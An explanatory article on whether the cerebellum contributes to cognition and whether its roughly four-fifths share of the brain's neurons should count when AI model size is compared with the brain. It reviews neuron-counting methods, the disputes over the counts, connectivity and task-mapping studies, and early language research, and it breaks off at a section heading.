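# Does the cerebellum contribute to human cognition, and does its neuron count matter when model size is compared with the brain?

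## What is the cerebellum made of, and how many neurons does it hold?

The cerebellum is a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, beneath the cerebral hemispheres. Its name is Latin for "little brain", and it accounts for about a tenth of the brain's mass. Neurologists long described it as an organ of movement because people with a damaged cerebellum stumble, slur their speech and lose fine control of their eyes, all of which a doctor can observe at the bedside. The idea that it also contributes to thought came later. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, point to a 1986 paper by Leiner, Leiner and Dow, who proposed it partly because the outer parts of the cerebellum had expanded in evolution along with the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the cerebral hemispheres.

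The cerebellum holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose much of it, or in rare cases grow up without one, can still think and talk. Fiez and Stoodley report that every well-studied case of a missing cerebellum involved impairments, such as late walking, slurred speech or delayed language. Even so, the cerebellum evidently does less of the brain's thinking than its share of neurons would suggest. It is therefore unclear whether someone estimating how large an artificial neural network would have to be to match the brain should count all the neurons, only those of the neocortex, or something other than neurons.

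### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells through branches called dendrites and sends an electrical pulse down an output fibre when the combined signal is strong enough. A synapse is a contact through which one neuron affects another. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength may change with learning. A parameter is an adjustable number in an artificial neural network, usually the strength of one connection. Training a network means adjusting its parameters until its outputs are right.

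The nearest biological counterpart of a parameter is therefore a synapse, not a neuron. If each of 100 artificial units is connected to each of another 100, the network has 200 units but 10,000 connection strengths. If each unit in the second group receives only four connections, the network still has 200 units but only 400 connection strengths. A neuron count is a poor guide to a parameter count unless one also knows how many connections each neuron has, and the most common neuron in the cerebellum has a very unusual number of them.

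### The path of a signal

The outer part of the cerebellum, the cerebellar cortex, is a thin, three-layered sheet folded around a core of white matter, which consists of nerve fibres. Clusters of neurons called the deep nuclei lie inside the white matter. *A journey through the anatomy of the cerebellum* (Tamanini, da Hora and colleagues, 2025) describes two main inputs to the cerebellum. Mossy fibres come from the spinal cord, from brainstem centres concerned with balance and arousal, and from the pontine nuclei, which relay signals from the neocortex through the brainstem. Climbing fibres come only from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem.

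Mossy fibres carry signals to the innermost layer of the sheet, where the granule cells are. Each of these tiny neurons receives only about four inputs, so it can respond only to a small combination of mossy-fibre signals. The granule cell sends one thin fibre up to the outermost layer, where it splits into a T shape, with two branches running sideways in opposite directions. Anatomists call it a parallel fibre because it runs alongside many others like it.

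The parallel fibres run through the dendrites of the Purkinje cells, the large neurons whose bodies form the middle layer. Each Purkinje cell spreads its dendrites in a flat sheet, which the parallel fibres cross at right angles. Each fibre can therefore touch many Purkinje cells in a row, and each Purkinje cell can receive signals from a very large number of granule cells.

Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. They inhibit neurons in the deep nuclei that would otherwise keep firing, so when a Purkinje cell fires more slowly, its targets fire faster. The deep nuclei then send the resulting signals to the rest of the brain.

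The climbing fibre skips the granule cells and winds directly around the dendrites of a Purkinje cell, where it has a powerful effect. According to *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area* (Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2020), some ten to fifteen Purkinje cells in a strip share the same climbing-fibre input and form a basic unit of cerebellar computation. Many theorists think the climbing fibre carries a teaching signal that changes the strength of parallel-fibre synapses. Basket and stellate cells inhibit Purkinje cells, and Golgi cells inhibit granule cells.

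The neocortex is built differently from the cerebellar cortex. It has six layers rather than three, and its main output excites other neurons. More importantly, neocortical neurons excite their neighbours and are excited by them in return, and distant neocortical areas send signals to each other in both directions. These loops let activity outlast the event that started it. Computer scientists call a network with such loops recurrent. In the cerebellar cortex, granule cells do not excite one another, and Purkinje cells do not excite any cells. A signal mostly passes through once, and any long-lasting loop of excitation has to run through other parts of the brain. Fiez and Stoodley warn that assumptions drawn from the neocortex may not transfer to the cerebellum. The warning also applies to neuron counts, since an extra granule cell does not add the same thing to a network as an extra neocortical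 neuron.

### Counting by dissolving

For decades, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, though no experiment supported that figure. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before settling, somewhat mysteriously, on 100 billion around 1991.

Neurons are hard to count partly because they are packed far more densely in some places than in others, so a count based on a few tissue samples can be badly wrong. The isotropic fractionator, a method that Herculano-Houzel and Lent introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a uniform suspension, in which researchers count the cell nuclei.

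Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, applied the method to the brains of four men who had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71 without cognitive impairment. They hardened the tissue in a fixative and separated each brain into the cerebellum, the cortex with the white matter beneath it, and everything else except the medulla. They left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because it had not been cut at the same level in every brain when the brains were removed. They ground each part in a detergent solution that breaks open cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells.

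They shook the suspension until the nuclei had spread evenly, coloured the DNA with a fluorescent dye and counted the nuclei in a tiny chamber of known volume under a microscope. To tell neurons from other cells they added an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei per sample for the label. The arithmetic is short:

neurons = (nuclei per millilitre) × (millilitres of suspension) × (fraction of nuclei with NeuN)

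The cerebellum had about 85 billion cells, of which 81 per cent carried the neuronal label, giving 69 billion neurons. The cortex had 16.3 billion neurons and the rest of the brain 0.7 billion, so the cerebellum held 80 per cent of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Each brain took four to six weeks to process.

The method's weak point is that NeuN antibodies, which it uses to label neurons, do not mark Purkinje cells or the neurons of the inferior olive and the dentate nucleus, the largest of the deep nuclei. This hardly affects the cerebellar total, because even 30 million missing Purkinje cells would add less than 0.1 per cent to 69 billion. It matters more for the "rest of the brain", where Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that their neuron count is too low. They also give an upper limit of about 8.4 billion, the number of cells of every type in that region. Even if all of those cells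 were neurons, which is not remotely plausible, the cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons would fall only from 80 to about 74 per cent.

### How firm are the numbers?

Stereology, an older family of methods, estimates cell numbers from thin sections of tissue. Investigators choose sections, and spots within them, by a systematic random rule, count the cells inside small three-dimensional probes, and scale up to the whole structure. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, stress that the method needs no assumptions about the shape, size or orientation of cells, and that it preserves the anatomy for later study. Tissue shrinkage during preparation can distort any estimate of volume.

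Stereologists have found more granule cells than the soup method suggests. *A quantitative study of the human cerebellum with unbiased stereological techniques* (Andersen, Korbo and Pakkenberg, 1992) estimated 101 billion in five elderly men. *Aging of the human cerebellum* (Andersen, Gundersen and Pakkenberg, 2003) found 109 billion in nineteen men aged 19 to 84. There was no overall loss in old age, but the anterior lobe, which is mainly involved in motor control, had lost 40 per cent of its granule and Purkinje cells.

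Azevedo and colleagues call their result compatible with earlier stereological work, and they can cite a 1975 count of 70 billion along with the 101 billion. That description seems generous, because the 2003 figure is more than 50% higher than theirs, and individuals in both studies varied too little for sampling chance to explain the gap. Either the two methods give different counts of granule cells or the two groups of men really differed. The two high counts are also not fully independent, since Andersen and Pakkenberg worked on both.

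Opinion on the isotropic fractionator itself is mostly favourable. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, calls the method validated. Walløe and colleagues, stereologists themselves, accept that it can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly.

Purkinje cells are easier to recognise because they are large and comparatively few, but counts of them differ by a factor of two. *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports an average of 15.4 million for twelve brains, and 14.8 million for the four known to be women's. The 1992 count of five men gave 30.5 million, and the 2003 count gave 28 million. Walløe and colleagues review work on infants that supports the higher figures. It found 12 to 14 million Purkinje cells in each half of the cerebellum, or about 24 to 28 million in total.

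The cerebellum has roughly 2,000 to 7,000 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, depending on which counts one combines. The two studies that counted both types in the same brains give a narrower range, 3,300 to 3,900. By the estimate of Walløe and colleagues, about 85 per cent of granule cells form after birth, and in the infants studied the number per Purkinje cell rose from 485 at one month to 2,700 near the end of the first year. The tens of billions of granule cells send signals to tens of millions of Purkinje cells, which in turn send signals to the dentate nucleus, which has only about 5 million neurons by the 1992 count.

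Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, also challenged the total of 86 billion in the journal *Brain*, objecting to the statistics rather than the method. The 2009 paper gives the mean, standard deviation, lowest value and highest value for four brains, which is enough to work out all four counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 8.1 / √4, or about 4 billion. For so small a sample, a 95 per cent interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean, so the interval for the average in men runs from about 73 to 99 billion.

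The only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. It gave an average of 67 billion neurons, with an interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion, which does not overlap with the men's. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling the count up in proportion to weight would bring it to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons, and the second lightest had the most. Goriely finds the other possible explanations for the gap (sex, age, undetected differences in laboratory procedure) no more convincing.

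Two researchers who work on such counts replied in the same journal. Lent, who took part in the 2009 study and led the later one, defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). According to the Darwinian Conservatism blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld agreed that it would be absurd to say every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but held that rough estimates and ranges are still worth having. Goriely has the stronger argument about precision, because nine brains with values from 62 to 95 billion do not support a two-digit average for humanity.

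The number of neurons in the cortex is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others.

For comparing a brain with a model, the cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons matters more than the total count, and it varies less between methods. Goriely's objection does not affect the share. Azevedo and colleagues' counts put it at 80 per cent. Stereological counts of men put it at about 83 per cent, using 109 billion granule cells and the 23 billion neocortical neurons that Walløe and colleagues report. The share is about four fifths by either method, although nobody knows the number of cerebellar neurons to within 30 billion.

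### Mass, surface and number

The cerebellum makes up a small part of the brain's mass, but its surface area nearly equals that of the neocortex, and it has far more neurons.

| | Cerebellum | Cortex | Cerebellum relative to cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, with white matter (Azevedo and colleagues) | 154 g | 1,233 g | 12% |
| Surface area (Sereno and colleagues) | 1,590 cm² | 2,038 cm² | 78% |
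| Neurons (Azevedo and colleagues) | 69 billion | 16 billion | 420% |

The surface figure is the newest of these. The folds of the cerebellum are so fine and tightly packed that an ordinary brain scan blurs them together. Sereno and colleagues scanned a preserved cerebellum for twelve hours in a very strong magnet, at a resolution of 0.19 millimetres, and used a computer to reconstruct and unfold the surface. The flattened surface was a strip almost a metre long and about ten centimetres wide. When they repeated the reconstruction with the scan coarsened to half a millimetre, they measured only half the area, which explains why earlier scans of living people had given much smaller values.

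However, the 78 per cent figure compares a single cerebellum, from one woman, with published averages of neocortical area for other women. In the five men of the 1992 study, the cerebellar surface averaged 1,160 square centimetres, with a standard deviation of 29 per cent of that average. The 78 per cent is therefore best read as "most of the neocortex's area", since even 1,160 square centimetres would be more than half of it.

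The rankings differ because cortical neurons are large, while the cerebellum's granule cells are among the smallest neurons. A cortical neuron has long dendrites and often a long output fibre, and the white matter containing these fibres makes up nearly half of the cortex's mass in the table. Dividing neurons by mass gives about 450 million per gram in the cerebellum and 13 million per gram in the cortex, a 34-fold difference. The difference per square centimetre of surface is smaller, around fivefold, because the cerebellar sheet is so thin.

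Which of the three measures is best depends on the purpose. Mass gives some indication of how much wiring and supporting tissue a structure has, and surface area of how many copies of a repeating local circuit could fit side by side. Neuron count is the number of separate signals the structure could in principle send. Of the three, neuron count most favors the cerebellum, which is made up almost entirely of tiny cells with four inputs each.

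### Four to one

Humans have much the same ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons as other mammals, so the huge number of neurons in the human cerebellum is not in itself a mark of human intelligence. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a comparison of species from several mammalian orders, found that the cerebellum gains about 4.1 neurons for every neuron the cortex gains. The human ratio, from Azevedo and colleagues' counts, is 4.2. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* gives 3.8 for the cat and the raccoon, 3.2 for the dog and 7.4 for the lion. Two species have far higher ratios, the brown bear at 37 and the African elephant at 45. The human cerebellum also has no more neurons than expected for its size. From the rule that fits other primates, Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a cerebellum of 154 grams should hold 78 billion neurons, somewhat more than they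 found.

Sereno and colleagues measured one macaque in the same way and found that its cerebellum had only a third of the neocortex's surface area, compared with more than three quarters in humans. They suggest that the cerebellum's expansion may have mattered for language and toolmaking. If the ratio of about four cerebellar neurons to each neocortical neuron also holds for macaques, the human cerebellum has fewer neurons per unit of area, relative to the neocortex, than the macaque's. However, the comparison is based on only two specimens, and the macaque's area may be a slight underestimate.

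Fiez and Stoodley take the joint growth of the cerebellum and neocortex as a sign that the two evolved as partners. If so, the cerebellum plausibly takes some part in thinking, because it serves a cortex that thinks. But the steady ratio between them cannot by itself show that the cerebellum contributes to language, since a cat has nearly the same ratio as a person and no language. Whether the cerebellum does contribute depends first on which parts of the neocortex it exchanges signals with.

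## Is the cerebellum connected to the parts of the brain that reason?

The motor view of the cerebellum owes much to Gordon Holmes, a British neurologist who examined soldiers with gunshot wounds to the back of the head in France during the First World War. He described problems with movement rather than thought. On the injured side, the soldiers' limbs were limp and slow to start moving. They overshot when they reached for things, and they could not turn a hand palm up and palm down in quick succession. Many of the wounds had damaged only one side of the cerebellum, so Holmes could compare the bad arm with the good one in the same man.

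Early anatomical studies gave little reason to doubt him. Buckner, Krienen and colleagues (2011) recount in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* that early researchers looked for connections between the cerebellum and the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the neocortex, which people use to plan and to hold things in mind. They found only a few. Theorists therefore tended to attribute the cerebellum's large growth in human evolution to skilled movement, especially of the hands.

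Leiner, Leiner and Dow challenged this view in 1986. They argued that if the cerebellum makes movements quick and smooth by working on signals from the motor cortex, it could do the same for mental skills by working on signals from the prefrontal cortex. Their proposal required a connection between the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum that nobody had properly demonstrated, but brain scans gave it some early support. In the late 1980s, Petersen and colleagues found that the right side of the cerebellum became active when people had to think of a verb to go with a noun, and the movements of speech did not seem to explain the activity.

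### From cortex to cerebellum and back

The neocortex and the cerebellum send signals to each other only through other brain regions. In *Networking of the Human Cerebellum*, De Benedictis, Rossi-Espagnet and colleagues (2022) describe the route. Neurons in the cortex send fibres down to the pontine nuclei in the brainstem. Neurons there send mossy fibres across the midline into the opposite half of the cerebellum, where the signal passes through granule cells to Purkinje cells. The Purkinje cells act on the dentate nucleus, which sends fibres back across the midline to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Thalamic neurons then send the result up to the cortex.

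Because the route crosses the midline twice, the left side of the cortex is connected mainly to the right side of the cerebellum. About 70 to 80 per cent of the fibres in the bundles that join the cerebellum to the rest of the brain connect opposite sides, and the rest stay on the same side.

De Benedictis and colleagues describe the loops as parallel channels. Signals from different cortical areas stay separate throughout the loop, and each channel sends its output back to the area that supplies most of its input. For example, the upper part of the dentate nucleus sends signals to the motor cortex, and the lower part sends them to the prefrontal cortex. In all of these loops, the cerebellum only adjusts the activity of neurons elsewhere that give the final command.

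### Following the loop with viruses

The prefrontal loop went unnoticed for so long because of the relays. Anatomists traditionally traced connections by injecting a substance that travels along a neuron's fibre and stops at its end. Using such a tracer, Schmahmann and Pandya showed in 1997 that several prefrontal areas in monkeys send fibres to the pontine nuclei, but the tracer could not show where in the cerebellum the signals went next.

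Peter Strick and colleagues solved this with viruses that pass from one neuron to another at synapses. Rabies virus spreads backwards, from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals, while a strain of herpes simplex virus spreads forwards. They inject a virus into one area of a monkey's cortex, wait long enough for it to cross a certain number of synapses, and then look for infected cells in the cerebellum. The forward-moving virus shows which parts of the cerebellum receive signals from the injected area, and the backward-moving virus shows which parts send signals to it.

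Anatomists divide the cerebellum from top to bottom into ten lobules, numbered I to X. Lobule VII takes up so much of the human cerebellum that its parts have their own names: Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIIb.

In 2003 Kelly and Strick injected virus into the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and found labelled cells in lobules V and VI and, further down, in lobules VIIb and VIII. Crus I and Crus II, which lie between, had none. Injecting area 46, a part of the prefrontal cortex, produced nearly the reverse pattern. They found the forward-moving virus in Crus II and the adjoining part of Crus I, the backward-moving virus in Crus II, and neither in the upper part of the cerebellum. The prefrontal cortex thus has its own loop with the cerebellum, separate from the motor loop.

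These experiments are the best evidence that the cerebellum exchanges signals with the parts of the brain that reason, because they trace chains of synapses in both directions. But they were done in monkeys, because people can't be injected with rabies, and they don't show how much of the human cerebellum takes part in such loops. There is reason to expect a larger share in humans than in monkeys. Association cortex, the parts of the neocortex that neither receive raw sensation nor directly command muscles, makes up more of the neocortex in humans than in monkeys or apes. According to *Functional Connectivity of the Cognitive Cerebellum* (Habas, 2021), lobule VII of the cerebellum expanded alongside the prefrontal part of association cortex.

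### Maps of people at rest

In living people, researchers study connections with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity rises and falls even when someone lies in the scanner doing nothing, and regions in the same circuit tend to rise and fall together. Neuroscientists call this correlation functional connectivity. It can reveal links that cross several synapses, whereas a conventional tracer stops at the first, so it suits a loop with several relays. But two regions can also correlate without being connected, for example because breathing affects both signals or a third region drives both.

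Buckner and colleagues scanned 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 and compared the activity of every point in the cerebellum with that of the whole neocortex. They had already sorted the neocortex into networks, which are sets of areas whose activity rises and falls together, and they assigned each point in the cerebellum to the network whose activity it matched best. They made one map from 500 of the participants and a second from the other 500, and the two were very similar.

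They also checked the method against the known order of the body parts in the upper cerebellum. Activity appeared in that order when 26 people moved a foot, a hand or the tongue in the scanner, and the resting data reproduced it. Other evidence suggests that the correlations depend on the wiring. A stroke on one side of the pons, where the fibres from the cortex cross, weakens the correlation between the cortex and the opposite half of the cerebellum but not the correlation on the same side.

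More than half of the cerebellum matched association networks, including all of Crus I and Crus II and parts of lobules VI, VIIb and IX. The motor areas took up a band near the top and a smaller patch near the bottom. The whole arrangement appears at least twice, in mirror-image copies that meet around Crus I and Crus II. There may be a third, smaller copy at the lower end.

However, Buckner and colleagues use "association" broadly. The term includes networks that direct attention to the outside world and link sensation to movement, as well as the control network, which is active in many kinds of demanding tasks, and the default network, which is active when people remember, imagine or think about others. So most of the cerebellum is linked to association cortex, but a smaller part is linked to the areas most involved in reasoning.

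The amount of cerebellum that matched each network was roughly proportional to the network's size in the neocortex. The exceptions were the primary visual and auditory areas, for which Buckner and colleagues found no counterpart in the cerebellum. Since most of the human neocortex is association cortex, this proportionality makes it less surprising that most of the cerebellum matched association networks.

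A map averaged over a thousand people blurs the differences between them. Xue, Kong and colleagues (2020) instead scanned two women 31 times each for *The detailed organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, collecting more than seven hours of usable resting data per person. They made one map of each woman's cerebellum from the odd-numbered sessions and another from the even-numbered ones. About 84 per cent of the cerebellum fell in the same network in both maps of the same woman, compared with only 43 per cent between the two women.

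Most of the cerebellum again matched association networks in both women, and several of these networks met near the border between Crus I and Crus II. With the sharper data, Xue and colleagues also found an area along the midline, missed in the group study, that followed the first visual areas of the cortex. The two women differed greatly. The same coordinates in a standard brain fell within a language network in one woman and part of the default network in the other, which is a reason for caution about claims that "Crus I does X".

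Researchers disagree about whether the control network takes up more than its proportionate share of the cerebellum. Marek and colleagues mapped ten heavily scanned people and found that it does. Xue and colleagues mapped two people and found no network consistently over-represented. Their sample is too small to overturn the earlier result, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the cerebellum as specialised for difficult thinking.

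### Which tasks engage it?

Resting maps link a part of the cerebellum to a part of the cortex, so the cerebellar part's function has to be inferred from what the cortical part does. King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues (2019) instead scanned people doing tasks, in *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*. Twenty-four people practised 26 tasks for about ten hours and then performed them in the scanner, in 35-second blocks over four sessions. The tasks included arithmetic, mental rotation, following unfamiliar rules, judging what another person believes, watching films and tapping out finger sequences. With variations of a task counted separately, there were 47 conditions.

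Nearly every laboratory task involves pressing buttons and moving the eyes, so cerebellar activity that seems to reflect thinking might instead reflect movement. To control for this, King and colleagues counted the button presses and eye movements in each task, estimated how much activity these movements accounted for, and removed it. Strong and varied responses remained across almost the whole cerebellum.

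The researchers then divided the cerebellum into ten regions by the tasks that activated them. Three were active during movements of the left hand, the right hand and the eyes, and a fourth responded mainly to watching other people's actions. The other six responded to mental demands: two to attention and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it), three to stories and language, and one to recalling one's own past. The two working-memory regions lay in Crus I and Crus II, one on each side. Overall, mental features explained activity in more of the cerebellum than motor features did.

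The borders of these regions had little to do with the visible folds. Responses at two points in the same lobule were hardly more alike than those at two equally distant points in different lobules (average correlations of 0.28 and 0.25), and the groove between Crus I and Crus II marked no change in function. The regions that King and colleagues drew from one set of tasks predicted where responses changed in another set much better than the lobules did, and they were also supported by data from 186 people in a separate project. Lobule names in this field are therefore best read as approximate locations.

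*A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* reports that parts of lobules VI and VII were consistently active during three kinds of task close to reasoning, in which people had to update what they held in mind, switch between rules or suppress a habitual response. In each half of the cerebellum, these parts form a shell around a more central zone that responds to social, linguistic and spatial tasks.

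Reasoning about other people has an especially clear location in the cerebellum. In the study by King and colleagues, working out whether someone holds a false belief strongly activated the middle of Crus I and Crus II on both sides. Much the same areas were active when participants rested or watched films.

### Is the cerebellum only echoing the cortex?

All of the scanning evidence shares a weakness, which Shahshahani, King and colleagues (2024) explain in *Selective recruitment of the cerebellum evidenced by task-dependent gating of inputs*. In the cerebellar cortex, the fMRI signal follows the input from mossy and climbing fibres, probably mainly the mossy fibres, rather than the output, which is the firing of the Purkinje cells. In humans, most mossy fibre input comes from the neocortex.

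Crus I could be active during a working memory task without contributing to it. If it receives signals from the prefrontal cortex, then whenever someone holds a telephone number in mind, prefrontal neurons would fire, the pons would pass a copy of their signals to Crus I, and the granule cells there would respond. A brain scan would then show the activity usually taken as evidence for a cerebellar role in memory, even if the output of the Purkinje cells made no difference to the task.

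Something like this seems to happen with grip strength. The harder people press with their fingers, the more active the hand area of the cerebellum becomes. Yet patients with cerebellar damage can generally grip about as hard as anyone else. A researcher who had only the scans would conclude that the cerebellum controls force.

The objection doesn't affect the monkey experiments, because the backward-moving virus showed that cerebellar output reaches the prefrontal cortex. It does apply to both resting and task maps, which depend on the same signal. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* gives the objection some numerical support. It describes a statistical model that predicts activity in the cerebellum from activity in the neocortex, using connection strengths that stay the same whatever the task. The model made fairly accurate predictions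 even for experiments it had not been fitted to. Shahshahani and colleagues, who built on the model, report that its best version explains about half of the reliable variation in cerebellar activity across tasks. Much of what scanners pick up in the cerebellum could therefore be a copy of cortical activity.

### Looking for more than an echo

The other half let Shahshahani and colleagues test the objection. Granule cells use a lot of energy, so it would be wasteful to send them every signal at full strength. If the brain turns up the input when a task needs the cerebellum, cerebellar activity during that task should exceed what the fixed model predicts from the cortex. There should be no excess if the cerebellum only receives a copy.

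They first tried this on movement, where the right answer is known. Sixteen people alternately pressed two keys with the middle and ring fingers, in some conditions harder (up to four times the baseline force) and in others faster (up to three times the baseline rate). Cerebellar damage impairs fast alternating movements, as Holmes saw in his soldiers, but largely spares force. So the excess should appear with faster tapping but not with harder pressing.

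They did find this. Both kinds of effort raised activity in the hand area of the cerebellum, but fast tapping raised it more than hard pressing did, although the model, based on cortical activity, had predicted the opposite. The statistical margin was thin. Across three versions of the model, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was between 0.016 and 0.049.

The same people then did a memory task. Six digits appeared one after another, and participants had to remember two, four or all six while the rest stayed on the screen. Afterwards they typed all six, either in order or backwards. A quarter of the trials stopped before the typing, which let the researchers separate brain activity related to taking in the digits from activity related to recalling them.

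The cerebellum was most active when people recalled six digits backwards, but the cortex was also most active then, and the model predicted the cerebellar activity well. The high activity therefore doesn't show that the cerebellum helps to rearrange items in memory, although it would usually be interpreted that way. Cerebellar activity clearly exceeded the prediction only when people were taking in six digits, and whether they would later recall them forwards or backwards made no significant difference.

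This counts against the idea that cerebellar activity in cognitive tasks only reflects input from the cortex, although it is a single result from sixteen people. It also narrows the claim, because the excess was missing when people reordered digits, the part of the task most like reasoning. As Shahshahani and colleagues point out, the test cannot show that the cerebellum is idle in such cases, because it might still do something useful with input of ordinary strength.

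There is also some doubt about what an excess means. The pontine nuclei or the granule layer could amplify cortical signals as they pass through. But the selection might already happen in the cortex, where some neurons send fibres to the pons and others do not. fMRI cannot tell these neurons apart, so if a task engaged more of the neurons that project to the pons, the cerebellum would receive more input without the cortex appearing more active. In all these cases, fMRI measures the cerebellum's input, not its output.

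A related problem is that the model cannot show whether cerebellar output changes what the cortex does, because it treats influence as running from cortex to cerebellum, although the two are connected in a loop. Irving, King and LeBel (2026) raise this problem in *From Contrasts to Representations*, an opinion article on imaging the cerebellum together with the neocortex. They also write that nobody has published the test with a cognitive task, but they overlook the digit experiment.

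### Which locations hold up?

Pooling many studies can make the evidence on the cerebellum more misleading, even though it ought to help with small samples and unusual tasks, because researchers have often left the lower part of the cerebellum out of their scans. It sits at the edge of the scanned area, and researchers interested in the frontal lobes would shift that area upwards. Irving and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of recent fMRI papers that claim to cover the whole brain leave out the cerebellum. The signal there is also poor. By some estimates, heartbeat and breathing account for up to 40 per cent of the signal around the cerebellum and brainstem.

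In *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography*, Magielse, Manoli and colleagues (2025) worked out how the missing scans affect pooled results. They took 1,109 studies, with about 16,000 participants, from a database of published brain activations. The reported peaks were concentrated in the upper cerebellum. The standard pooling method tests whether peaks cluster more than they would if scattered evenly, so with these data it finds a cluster near the top for almost any mental function. The maps for different functions were much alike, with a typical correlation of 0.66.

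Their correction tests whether the peaks for one function cluster at a spot more than would be expected from how often studies of every kind report that spot. With this correction, the typical correlation between maps fell to 0.05. They say the bias also affects the map in *A Functional Atlas of the Cerebellum Based on NeuroSynth Task Coordinates*, an earlier paper that pooled studies and described its map as a reasonably accurate estimate of how the cerebellum is organised.

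Movement clustered in lobules V, VI and VIII, as expected. Cognition as a whole clustered in right Crus I, working memory in right lobule VI and Crus I, and social cognition in Crus I and Crus II on both sides. These locations agree reasonably well with the task battery, the resting maps and, for the prefrontal loop, the monkey tracing. When Magielse and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of the studies, only movement reached the threshold consistently, and cognition did so to a lesser extent.

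Reasoning was one of the 18 categories, out of 32, whose peaks did not cluster anywhere. A second, larger database did show a cluster for "inference", but a computer had labelled those studies by the words in their text, and brain-imaging papers also use that word when they discuss statistics. The lack of a cluster for reasoning is not strong evidence against a cerebellar role, because the correction discounts any area that is active in many kinds of task. Such areas include the parts of lobules VI and VII that respond to mental effort in general, and reasoning may well engage them. Still, the study does not support the idea that the cerebellum has a distinct reasoning area.

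The language peaks unexpectedly clustered in left lobule VI. Most people's language areas are in the left cortex, which is wired to the right side of the cerebellum, so one would expect the peaks on the right, where King and colleagues had found their main language region. Pooled peaks are an imprecise way to locate a function whose position varies so much from person to person, and researchers who study language in the cerebellum increasingly map it in each individual separately.

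## Does the cerebellum process language?

In the 1980s, Petersen and colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer, to compare two tasks. People either repeated a noun aloud or said a verb that went with it, such as "eat" for "cake". The right outer part of the cerebellum was more active when people came up with verbs than when they repeated nouns.

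The repetition task was included to account for movement. Speaking requires fast, precise control of the lips, tongue and breath, and cerebellar damage slurs speech, so the cerebellum would probably be active in anyone who talks in a scanner. People say one short word aloud in both tasks, so subtracting the repetition scan from the verb scan should cancel most of the activity related to speaking and leave the activity related to finding the verb.

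Later work supports this reading. Ashida (2019) found that articulatory movements activated the inner part of lobule VI on both sides, whereas generating verbs activated right lobule VI and Crus I. In King and colleagues' task battery, people thought of the verbs without saying them, and Xue and colleagues point out that a large area near right Crus I and Crus II still responded.

Petersen's comparison made movement an unlikely explanation, but the cerebellum might still have been helping with mental effort in general. To find a verb, people have to keep the noun in mind, think of candidates and choose one. Ashida's area for verb generation overlapped with an area for holding words in memory, and the area in King and colleagues' study overlapped with one that responded when people judged what someone else believed. In *Language and the Cerebellum*, Jobson, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) found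 that language comprehension, working memory and movement activated mostly separate parts of the cerebellum, with some overlap.

### A test that isolates language

In 2010, Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues introduced a task called a language localizer, which separates language from effort more cleanly. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. People in an fMRI scanner read sentences and lists of pronounceable made-up words. Each sequence has twelve items, shown one at a time for 450 milliseconds each. After each sequence, a drawing of a hand appears, and people press a button to show that they are awake.

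Both kinds of sequence require people to look at letters, keep up with the pace and press a button, and a reader could silently sound out either. Only the sentences contain meaningful words and grammar, so a part of the brain that responds more to them probably processes meaning or grammar. It might also respond because sentences bring people and scenes to mind, so researchers need further tests before they call it a language area.

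The researchers look for language areas separately in each person. They first overlay the brain maps of hundreds of people and draw generous outlines around the places where many of the brains respond to sentences. Within each outline, they pick the 10 per cent of voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain) with the strongest preference for sentences in that person. They then measure how those voxels respond in a different run of the task.

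The separate run matters because scans are noisy. If someone picks the 100 most responsive voxels out of 1,000, those voxels will look responsive in the same data even if none of them is involved in language. The noise will be different in a new run, so only a real preference for sentences will show up again.

Picking voxels separately for each person matters because language areas vary in position and often lie next to areas that respond to any difficult task. Wolna and colleagues measured how much more the left posterior superior temporal gyrus, a neocortical area long associated with language, responded to sentences than to a hard memory task. The difference was 1.39 when they averaged over the whole area as defined by a standard atlas, and 2.80 when they used each person's own language voxels. Such averaging probably blurs results at least as much in the cerebellum, where the two women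 mapped by Xue and colleagues had matching networks in less than half of the structure.

### Four regions that respond to language

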